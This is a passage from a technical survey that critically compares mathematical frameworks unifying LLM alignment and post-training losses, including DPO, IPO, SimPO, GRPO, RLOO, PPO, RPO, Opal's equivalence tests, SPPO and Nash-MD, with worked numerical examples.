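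The shared ideal policy in f-PO also depends on having a reward score for each response. Ordinary preference data records only which response won, so Han and colleagues replace the scores with near-certain labels, $1-\epsilon$ for the winner and $\epsilon$ for the loser. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out that this simplified version does not preserve the original optimum in general. The theorem that unifies the family therefore does not cover the losses that people would run on ordinary preference data. For example, when judges split 80 to 20 on a pair, DPO's ideal margin is 1.39, but the simplified EXO loss with $\epsilon = 0.01$ has its minimum at 2.76, and shrinking $\epsilon$ pushes that minimum higher.

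Han and colleagues report the top score on 16 of 20 benchmark measures. For those runs, they replaced DPO's margin with SimPO's because it worked better, and they reported the best result from a range of divergences. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, their method beat SimPO by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points after correcting for length. The extra tuning could explain a lead that small, and the theorem does not cover the method with SimPO's margin.

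### When a framework fits everything

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, go furthest. They replace DPO's reference policy with a "prior" $\zeta$ that the designer can choose:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI\text{-}DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\zeta(y_w)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\zeta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

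Here $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$. The name stands for mutual information DPO. With the best prior that does not depend on the prompt, the KL penalty becomes the mutual information between prompts and responses, which measures how much the prompt reveals about the response. But the priors that recover existing methods all depend on the prompt, including DPO's $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so this motivation does not apply to them.

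Tutunov and colleagues recover eight methods. The framework is informative for the three whose prior is a fixed distribution. R-DPO, for example, adds a length term to DPO's margin, and its prior is the reference policy with long responses made less likely. R-DPO's ideal policy is therefore the one DPO would reach from a reference model that gives shorter responses.

For the other five, including SimPO, the prior contains the policy being trained. The derivation of the ideal policy no longer holds, because it treats the prior as fixed. SimPO's prior must also take different values for winning and losing responses, so Tutunov and colleagues assume that no response wins one comparison and loses another. A prior that depends on which response won is hard to interpret as a belief held before the comparison.

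Their recipe for finding priors is to write down a method's loss and solve for the $\zeta$ that reproduces it. With no limits on $\zeta$ this nearly always works. Take any score $s(x,y)$ and the loss $-\log\sigma(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l))$, and set

$$\zeta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(-\frac{s(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Then $\alpha\log(\pi_\theta/\zeta)$ equals $s$, and the loss is a special case of MI-DPO. This holds even if the score doesn't depend on the policy, such as the number of commas in the response, and training would then leave the policy unchanged. We therefore learn very little about a method from the fact that it fits into MI-DPO, except that it uses a logistic loss on pairs.

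The same freedom undermines their suggestion to optimise the prior along with the policy. They prove that this reaches a loss at least as low as with any fixed prior. But a flexible prior can lower the loss by assigning low values to winners and high values to losers, without changing the policy. They ran no experiments, so there is no evidence that the lower loss improves a model.

A free choice of function is not a defect in itself, since ΨPO and GPO have one too but still make predictions because they keep other things fixed. ΨPO applies one function to every preference probability, so any bounded $\Psi$, even an untried one, keeps the policy's margins finite under unanimous preferences. GPO fixes the margin and varies only the shape of the loss, which excludes KTO and led to a prediction about $\beta$ that experiments could have contradicted. MI-DPO makes similar predictions only when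 the prior is restricted to a distribution that could have been written down before training. For SimPO and the other methods whose priors contain the trained policy, MI-DPO supplies a common notation, which may help readers compare formulas but does not explain why the methods work.

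## Frameworks that also cover reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The frameworks in the previous section all start from a loss on recorded preferences. SFT has no rejected responses and PPO has no fixed dataset, so neither fits into ΨPO or GPO. To include them, researchers usually compare gradients, since each method trains the policy by making some responses more likely and others less likely, whatever its objective.

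### The policy gradient

Take one prompt, a known reward and no KL penalty. The average reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$ over all responses, and only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters $\theta$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

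A developer can improve the policy by sampling a response, scoring it, and raising its log-probability by a step proportional to the score. This method is called REINFORCE (Williams, 1992). In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) point out that the step looks like an SFT update, except that the model being trained wrote the response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* shows that adding the KL penalty changes the multiplier from the score $r$ to $r - \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

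REINFORCE's gradient estimates are noisy. If every reward is positive, each update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and only the differences in size between these pushes distinguish better responses from worse ones. Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce this noise, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, and the methods below differ mainly in how they calculate it.

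REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) samples $K$ responses to a prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

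Suppose a model answers a maths question four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one answer is correct, RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −0.33. GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58, which is the same update made 1.73 times larger. If two answers are correct, RLOO gives ±0.67 and GRPO gives ±1, which is 1.5 times larger. So the two methods update in the same direction for each question but weight the questions differently.

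PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is older and more elaborate. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from a partial response, and uses those predictions to calculate an advantage $A_t$ for each token. It also reuses each batch of responses for several updates, because sampling is expensive. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right],\qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}$$

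Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops raising a good token's probability once it is 20% higher than under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and stops lowering a bad token's probability once it is 20% lower.

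GRPO keeps the clipping but needs no value model, which in PPO is typically about as large as the policy. For token $t$ of response $i$, it calculates

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

The objective is the average of this quantity, first over the tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses in the group. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy. PPO for language models usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward instead.

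### DeepSeekMath's gradient coefficients

Shao and colleagues also proposed a scheme for comparing methods. They write the gradient of each one as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t GC(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Each method has three components: the data source $\mathcal{D}$, the reward function that judges responses, and the gradient coefficient $GC$, which sets how strongly to raise or lower each token's probability. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples answers, keeps the correct ones, and trains on them as in SFT.

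| Method | Data source | Reward function | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed dataset | Human selection of the data | 1 |
| RFT | Samples from the SFT model | Rule | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Online RFT | Samples from the current policy | Rule | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| DPO | Pairs sampled from the SFT model | Human preference, or a rule in maths | $\pm\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ |
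| PPO | Samples from the current policy | Reward model | $A_t$ |
| GRPO | Groups sampled from the current policy | Reward model | $A_i + \beta\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ |

Under GRPO, the correct answer above has an advantage of 1.73, and Shao and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.04. If the reference policy gives one of the answer's tokens a probability of 0.2 and the current policy gives it 0.4, the coefficient is $1.73 + 0.04 \times (0.5 - 1) = 1.71$. The penalty subtracts 0.02 because the token is already more likely than under the reference policy.

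The DPO row omits a factor of $\beta$, which is harmless because adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. But Shao and colleagues also calculate the implicit rewards $\hat r$ token by token, whereas DPO's weight depends on the whole response. The PPO and GRPO rows assume a single update per batch, so $\rho$ is 1 and clipping has no effect. Shao and colleagues trained this way, but many other users of PPO and GRPO make several updates per batch.

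In the GRPO row, the term $(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ equals $-\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ when averaged over tokens sampled from the policy. This is the forward KL rather than the standard RLHF penalty, so it leads to a different optimal policy. $D_{i,t}$ is an unbiased estimate of the standard penalty, but its gradient is a biased estimate of that penalty's gradient because it omits the parameters' effect on which tokens the policy samples.

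The common form proves little by itself, because by the chain rule any loss computed from the log-probabilities of responses has a gradient of this form. The coefficient is the loss's derivative with respect to each log-probability. A method that trained a model to give wrong answers would also fit, with a coefficient of 1 for wrong answers and 0 for correct ones.

Two methods with the same coefficient can also have different objectives. RFT and online RFT differ only in their data source. Suppose the SFT model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, by geometry 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. RFT imitates the successful samples, so its ideal policy (leaving aside the division by length) uses algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%. Online RFT maximises the total probability of a correct answer, so any mixture of algebra and geometry is equally good. When Shao and colleagues trained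 a 1.3-billion-parameter model both ways, the results on two maths benchmarks were similar at first, but online RFT was clearly ahead by the end.

GRPO did even better than online RFT in the same experiment, which the paper attributes to GRPO's more informative coefficient. But GRPO also used a reward model where online RFT used a rule, so the two methods differed in two of the framework's three components.

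### Adding the objectives together

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, make a stronger claim, that SFT and reinforcement learning optimise a single objective. They write each gradient as a product of four parts:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{stable}}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{den}}}\cdot\hat A\cdot\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$$

The first part is 0 where clipping removes a token's gradient and 1 elsewhere. $\hat A$ is the advantage. Lv and colleagues call the denominator the "reference policy", but it is written here as $\pi_{\mathrm{den}}$ because it is not the frozen model of RLHF. For SFT, the denominator is the current policy and the advantage is 1, which gives the usual SFT gradient, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. For PPO and GRPO, the denominator is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. Some methods train on other models' solutions whose original probabilities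 are unavailable, so they set the denominator to 1.

The common objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \mu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{demo}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{demo}}$ is whoever wrote the demonstrations and $\mu$ sets how closely to follow them. The gradient of the first term is the policy gradient, and the gradient of the second is the SFT gradient. The algebra is right, but reinforcement learning alone optimises only the first term and SFT only the second. One could combine any two goals this way, including a preference for short answers and a preference for long ones. The formula describes a method that pursues both goals, and it doesn't show that they are the same goal.

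Such a method can still be useful. In Lv and colleagues' experiments with Qwen models, Hybrid Post-Training samples eight answers to each question. It trains on a demonstration if all eight are wrong, and otherwise uses reinforcement learning. This exploits a difference between the two kinds of training, because when all eight answers are wrong, every GRPO advantage is zero and only a demonstration can show the model what a correct answer looks like. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method averaged 52.7% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for SFT, 43.1% for GRPO and 46.5% for SFT followed by GRPO.

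### What normalisation does to the objective

Davis and Recht narrowed the problem to rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in that setting they could work out which objective each method's weights imply. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given question correctly. They show that several popular methods maximise the average of some increasing function $h(p)$ over the questions. The slope of $h$ is the weight that a method puts on improving $p$ for each question:

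| Method | $h(p)$ | Weight at $p$ = 5% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

GRPO's row comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. Researchers usually justify the division as noise reduction, but it also gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions. The rejection sampling row assumes an average over only the correct answers. Shao and colleagues' online RFT averages over all the samples, so it has the same objective as REINFORCE.

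With a single question, all three objectives rank policies identically. They also have the same best policy if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly. Their rankings can differ when improving on one question lowers accuracy on another. For example, one model might answer each of two questions correctly 60% of the time, while a second model scores 100% on one and 10% on the other. REINFORCE's objective ranks the first model higher because its average accuracy is 60% rather than 55%, and the logarithm does too. GRPO's objective ranks the second higher, by 1.89 to 1.77.

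Davis and Recht compare choosing $h$ to choosing between hinge loss and log loss in classification, where the best option varies by task. They see no reason to prefer any $h$ to plain $p$. Their arcsine result applies to an idealised GRPO with large groups, no clipping and no KL penalty.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* extends the point to two of GRPO's variants. When $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. GRPO divides by this number, Dr. GRPO skips the division, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. Skipping the division brings the objective back to $p$, so Dr. GRPO is closer to REINFORCE than to GRPO in this respect.

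### Whether GRPO is secretly DPO

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, whose subtitle is "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", also start from right-or-wrong rewards. If a share $\hat p$ of the group is correct, the GRPO gradient without clipping or a KL penalty is

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,\big(\bar g^{+} - \bar g^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar g^{+}$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct answers and $\bar g^{-}$ is the average over the wrong ones. A DPO update is likewise a positive weight times the gradient for the winner minus the gradient for the loser. Wu and colleagues call any loss with a gradient of this type contrastive, whatever the weights, and conclude that GRPO is an online form of direct preference optimisation.

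Two later papers reach similar results. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the contrast with clipping included. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping, the GRPO and DPO gradients are built from the same pairwise differences and "differ only by positive weighting".

Positive weights can still change the direction of an update. If one pair of responses pushes a parameter up and another pushes it down by the same amount, weighting the pairs 0.9 and 0.1 raises the parameter, and swapping the weights lowers it. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns that pair. GRPO's weight depends on the rest of the group rather than on the implicit rewards, which is why, as Gaikwad proves, GRPO is not equivalent to DPO.

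Clipping breaks the pairwise form altogether. Suppose that after a few updates on the same batch, the tokens of a correct answer are 25% more likely than when the policy sampled them, and those of a wrong answer are 10% less likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the correct answer from the gradient but keeps the wrong one, so the update only makes the wrong answer less likely.

A group needs at least two responses to contain a contrast. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 if one response is right and the other wrong, and both are zero otherwise. RLOO with two responses gives the same advantages. Davis and Recht's formula gives $h(p) = p$ for groups of two, so two-response GRPO has the same objective as REINFORCE, while large groups have the arcsine objective. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected advantages for two responses and for large groups differ by a factor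 of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor accounts for the change in objective, although they argue that group size affects only how precisely GRPO estimates its gradient. They describe the factor as a design choice and leave open whether it helps.

Their experiment compared groups of 2 with groups of 16. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems, in five runs for each group size, and tested them on five benchmarks. Groups of 2 used 12.5% as many generated responses (150,000 instead of 1.2 million) and 21% of the training time, and kept 98.1% of the average performance.

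That last figure includes what the models could do before training. By average accuracy in the published results, training with groups of 2 produced about 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 did. DS-1.5B did worse with small groups on all five benchmarks, and got only about 85% of the improvement it got with large ones. Given 32 attempts at each problem in the AIME 2025 competition, it solved 46.8% after training with small groups and 56.4% after training with large ones. However, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the MATH dataset did slightly better on average with small groups.

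Pairs may work poorly on hard questions because they rarely contain both a right and a wrong answer. If a model is right 10% of the time, a pair contains both 18% of the time, compared with about 81% for a group of 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends pairs mainly for questions that the model gets right 30–70% of the time. Wu and colleagues argue that eight pairs spread over training are at least as likely to include a correct answer as one group of 16. This is true if the policy is improving and the total number of responses is equal, but in their main experiment the pairs had only an eighth as many responses.

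The experiment is good evidence that small groups are efficient for maths, but weak evidence for a link with DPO, because both arms were GRPO and neither used DPO's loss or a fixed dataset. Someone who viewed two-response GRPO as RLOO would have expected the same result. "Secretly DPO" is therefore justified in the sense that the GRPO and DPO gradients share a form, for right-or-wrong rewards and before clipping.

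In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO is equivalent to training with a model that scores the individual steps of an answer. Their proof assumes one update per batch. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao and colleagues reinterpret GRPO as a method that can learn from responses written by a different policy. These descriptions are compatible, since one formula can be rewritten in many ways, and each draws attention to a different part of it.

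### Matching rewards

Two further frameworks compare what the methods try to match. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, sort methods into four groups under the name UDRRA:

1. Match the policy to a target distribution built from the reward. PPO belongs here, as does Soft Actor-Critic, a method from general reinforcement learning.
2. Match the policy's implicit reward to the true reward, which requires the normalising sum $Z(x)$.
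3. Match differences between rewards, so that $Z(x)$ cancels.
4. Match the probability that one response beats another, which requires only recorded choices. DPO belongs here.

Each approach in the list needs less information about the reward than the one before it. Su and colleagues prove that the first three have the same target, provided that they all include the reference policy or all omit it. For responses A, B and C from the previous section, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the target probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 with the reference policy and 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 without it. If PPO has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, its target is to answer C every time. All three cases fall under the first heading.

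Su and colleagues also say they have proved that DPO's target policy is not the one in Rafailov and colleagues' paper. This can't hold under the usual assumptions that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data covers every response, because DPO's loss is then lowest at the policy in that paper, regardless of where the responses came from. The data source does matter outside those assumptions. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses DPO for general preferences and finds that its optimum usually has no closed form and must satisfy a condition that involves how the response pairs were sampled.

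Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, turn the idea of matching into a single loss, RPO. For two responses it is

$$\mathbb{D}\big[\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\,\big\|\,\eta\,r^\star(x,y_1) - \eta\,r^\star(x,y_2)\big]$$

Here $r^\star$ is the target reward, $\eta$ scales it, and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the mismatch between the two gaps. The objective is IPO when $\mathbb{D}$ is a squared distance and the target gap is ½, and DPO when $\mathbb{D}$ is a KL divergence between the two implied choice probabilities and the target gap is infinite. The infinite target gap is another way to explain why DPO keeps widening the margin on unanimous pairs.

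RPO also extends to several responses per prompt. If the developer samples them from the current policy, sets $\eta$ to 1, and applies the squared distance after subtracting the average of the other responses, RPO has exactly the same gradient as RLOO on the KL-penalised reward. The coefficients are equal, so this is a closer link between direct alignment and reinforcement learning than a shared form of gradient.

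Sun and colleagues say that the framework leaves out PPO, which assigns credit to individual tokens. They list SimPO as a special case if $\gamma$ is zero and the log of the reference probability is proportional to length, but admit that such a reference is not a valid probability distribution. The formulas still differ under these conditions, because using that reference subtracts a multiple of the length from the log-probability, whereas SimPO divides the log-probability by the length.

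Sun and colleagues used RPO to change one ingredient at a time. A large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, played the part of the true judge, so they could measure how well each method satisfied the judge it was meant to satisfy. (MT-Bench, a popular public benchmark, fluctuated too much to show any trend.) They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and recorded how often the judge preferred the result to the SFT model:

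| Loss | Responses | Reward in training | 8B win rate | 70B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Offline, 2 per prompt | True judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | Offline, 2 | True judge | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| KTO | Offline, 2 | True judge | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO, squared | Offline, 4 | True judge | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| RPO, KL | Offline, 4 | True judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO, squared (RLOO) | Online, 4 | True judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
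| RPO, KL | Online, 4 | True judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RPO, squared (RLOO) | Online, 4 | Learned model | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| RPO, KL | Online, 4 | Learned model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

The squared loss has the same formula offline and online, but sampling from the current policy raised its win rate by 18 points on the smaller model and 2 on the larger. The two online losses have the same ideal policy, because both reach zero only when the implicit rewards match the true ones up to a constant. Their win rates were equal on the smaller model, but the KL version's was 7 points higher on the larger one. That gap is based on one run of each loss, and Sun and colleagues report that RLOO's training broke down partway through.

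The source of the reward made the largest difference. In the last two rows, Sun and colleagues replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on its recorded preferences, as in ordinary RLHF. Both online methods then did worse than every offline one. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell.

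## Formal tests of whether two objectives are the same

Fitting many methods into one formula shows that they have something in common, but seldom shows that two of them differ. Gaikwad (2025), in *Opal*, set out to do both. Given two objectives, the Opal procedure should produce either a proof that they are equivalent or a small numerical example that separates them. Gaikwad first posted the work in September 2025 and has since rewritten it, with new theorems, as *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*

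In the first version, Gaikwad required the reference policy's contribution to the margin to be the same for every prompt, and the worked example of DPO set this contribution to a constant 0.10. In real DPO the contribution varies between pairs of responses, so DPO itself failed the test. The current version fixes this serious fault by treating the reference policy's log-probability as part of each response's score.

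### How Opal compares two objectives

Opal describes a method by how it calculates the margin $\Delta(y,z)$ between two responses to the same prompt. The calculation starts from a score for each response, usually its log-probability, and uses three operations:

- Add gives each response a bonus $\phi$, so the margin becomes $\Delta(y,z) + \phi(y) - \phi(z)$.
- Reweight multiplies the margin by a weight $\omega(x,y,z)$.
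- Link passes the margin through a function $g$.

DPO starts from the policy's log-probabilities, adds a bonus of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to each response, multiplies by $\beta$, and applies the logistic loss.

A method is reducible if it meets three conditions. The margins must come from a score for each response, so that they add up to zero around any cycle (transitivity). Any weight may depend on the prompt but not on the pair (pair-independence). The link must always rise or always fall (strict monotonicity).

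Operations of the same kind then merge, and every reducible method takes the canonical form

$$\mathrm{Add}[\Phi]\circ\mathrm{Reweight}[s(x)]\circ\mathrm{Link}[g],\qquad \sum_y \Phi(y) = 0$$

The condition on the right removes constants that don't affect margins. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the log-ratios of DPO's ideal policy were −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Subtracting their average gives −1, 0 and 1, and so does subtracting the average from the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Opal's software converts the centred score into a short code, called a hash, and counts methods with the same hash as equivalent.

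If a condition fails, the test outputs a witness, which is a set of numbers that no canonical form can reproduce. For example, suppose a method puts A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and C ahead of A by 1. These margins add up to 3 around the cycle rather than 0, so no scores for A, B and C could have produced them.

Gaikwad applied the procedure to 33 methods, some from RLHF and some from learning to rank, an older field that trains systems to order items such as search results. Of these, 25 were reducible, yielding 14 distinct canonical forms. Five, including GRPO and KTO, failed pair-independence. The other three, including PPO, were out of scope because they work with tokens or sampled responses rather than margins.

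Ten of the 25 reducible methods share DPO's canonical form. The other 15 are spread over 13 forms, nearly all of which contain a single method. Gaikwad concludes that much of the field's variety comes from rephrasing a few objectives, but most of the evidence for this is the DPO group.

### The GRPO witness

To show that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO, Gaikwad takes four responses to one prompt and calculates GRPO's advantages twice, first for a group containing only a and b, then for all four:

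| Response | Reward | Advantage in the group of two | Advantage in the group of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| b | 0.6 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| c | 0.3 | | −0.29 |
| d | −0.2 | | −1.43 |

The margin between a and b is 2.0 in the first group and 0.91 in the second. (Gaikwad gives 0.89, using a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 0.438.) In a reducible method, the margin between two responses cannot depend on which other responses are in the batch.

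The difference in group size doesn't cause the change. If the group still had four members but c and d both had rewards of 0.8, the standard deviation would be 0.14 and the margin between a and b would be 2.83.

RLOO is a different matter. Gaikwad rejects it for the same reason as GRPO, and argues that any form of batch normalisation violates pair-independence. But from the formula in the RLHF Book, the difference between two RLOO advantages in a group of $K$ is

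$$A_a - A_b = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(r_a - r_b)$$

In a group of four, the margin between a and b is therefore 0.53 regardless of how the other two responses score, and it changes only if the developer changes the group size. Subtracting an average preserves this pair-independence, but dividing by the group's standard deviation does not.

### Whether the link matters

Gaikwad lists IPO as meeting all three conditions, including monotonicity, but IPO's squared loss is not monotone. It falls until the margin reaches its target, then rises. With $\beta = 0.5$ the target is 1, so margins of 3 and −1 both give a loss of 4, although the first favours the preferred response and the second the rejected one. Gaikwad's proof of the canonical form merges the final loss into the link, so calling the squared function a final loss rather than a link would not restore monotonicity.

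It's also unclear whether objectives that differ only in their link $g$ belong in different classes. Gaikwad argues that a strictly monotone link either keeps or flips the sign of every margin, so it cannot change which response a method prefers. (This requires $g(0)=0$. Subtracting 0.5 from every margin is strictly monotone, but it turns 0.3 into −0.2.) If the link doesn't matter, DPO and IPO belong in the same class, because both score a response by the log-ratio between policy and reference. The instructions for computing the hash support this, as they use only the score. But the theorem's canonical form includes $g$, which would put DPO and IPO in different classes.

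DPO and IPO should be treated as different objectives for most purposes. They put the log-ratios of A, B and C in the same order, but with $\beta = 1$ DPO's ideal policy gives C 53% of the time and IPO's gives it 26%. Changing $\beta$ cannot always reconcile them, because the ratio between their ideal margins varies with the strength of the preference. At the same $\beta$, DPO's ideal margin is 4.6 times IPO's when 80% of judges prefer one response, and 9.4 times IPO's when 99% do. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* derives a closed formula for IPO's optimum under general preferences, whereas DPO's optimum usually has none.

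Two objectives with the same canonical score and strictly increasing links can also have different optima. The logistic and exponential losses both fall as the margin grows, but when judges split 80 to 20, the logistic loss is lowest at a scaled margin of 1.39 and the exponential loss at 0.69. This is a counterexample to Gaikwad's argument, in an appendix, that such objectives have the same stationary points, where training can stop. Changing $\beta$ for one loss would make the trained policies match in this case, but with the same $\beta$ they differ.

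One problem is that the proof of the equivalence theorem equates having the same canonical score with ranking responses in the same order. Scores of (−1, 0, 1) and (−3, 1, 2) both sum to zero and rank three responses identically, but they are different canonical scores. Equal hashes therefore establish more than a shared ranking, and objectives with different hashes may still rank responses the same way.

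Gaikwad warns that equivalent methods can have different gradients, reach different parameters, respond differently to outliers and have different theoretical guarantees. For the logistic loss, the guaranteed limit on lost reward shrinks with the square root of the excess loss, while for the hinge loss it shrinks in proportion to the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore gives a limit on the order of 0.1 for the logistic loss and 0.01 for the hinge loss. Gaikwad advises choosing between equivalent methods by numerical stability and ease of implementation, which is sensible if the equivalence classes are right.

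### SPPO and Nash-MD against their own papers

Gaikwad's worked example of an equivalence is DPO and Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). The margin Gaikwad gives for SPPO "after simplification" is exactly DPO's margin, and Gaikwad concludes that "Switching from DPO to SPPO does not change the optimization target".

The loss in the original paper is quite different. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, treat training as a game in which the policy plays against its previous version. In each round the current policy $\pi_t$ writes several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates each one's win rate against the group. Training then minimises

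$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate and $\eta$ sets the step size. A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its current probability, and one that wins more should become more likely.

For comparison with DPO, Wu, Sun and colleagues also give the loss for a single pair with a known winner. Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-ratios of the winner and loser, each multiplied by $\beta = 1/\eta$. Then

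$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(a-b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(b+\tfrac12\right)^2$$

If $a$ and $b$ both rise by 1, DPO's loss does not change. SPPO's loss rises from 0 to 2 if it was at its minimum. It is a pointwise loss, and no function of the margin can reproduce it. Rearranging the squares shows what it does resemble:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \tfrac12\,(a-b-1)^2 + \tfrac12\,(a+b)^2$$

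The first term is half of IPO's loss, and the second stops the two log-ratios from drifting up or down together. Wu, Sun and colleagues wanted this because a pairwise loss can widen the gap between winner and loser without making the winner any more likely. They report that SPPO beat iterated versions of DPO and IPO on several benchmarks, which suggests that the simplification leaves out something important.

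SPPO also fails the test that excludes GRPO. Suppose a always beats b. In a group containing only those two, and counting a tie with oneself as half a win, their estimated win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.5. Adding two responses that always lose to both changes the win rates to 0.875 and 0.625, a gap of 0.25, so the target for the same pair halves because of the other responses in the group. This effect disappears in very large groups, but so does most of the effect in GRPO's witness, since the standard deviation of a very large group depends only on the prompt and the current policy.

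Nash-MD is even further from DPO. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

During training, the current policy generates one response and a mixture of the current and initial policies generates the other. The first response's reward is the predicted probability that it beats the second. A policy-gradient update uses this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The method uses neither a fixed set of winning and losing responses nor a logistic loss on the policy's margin.

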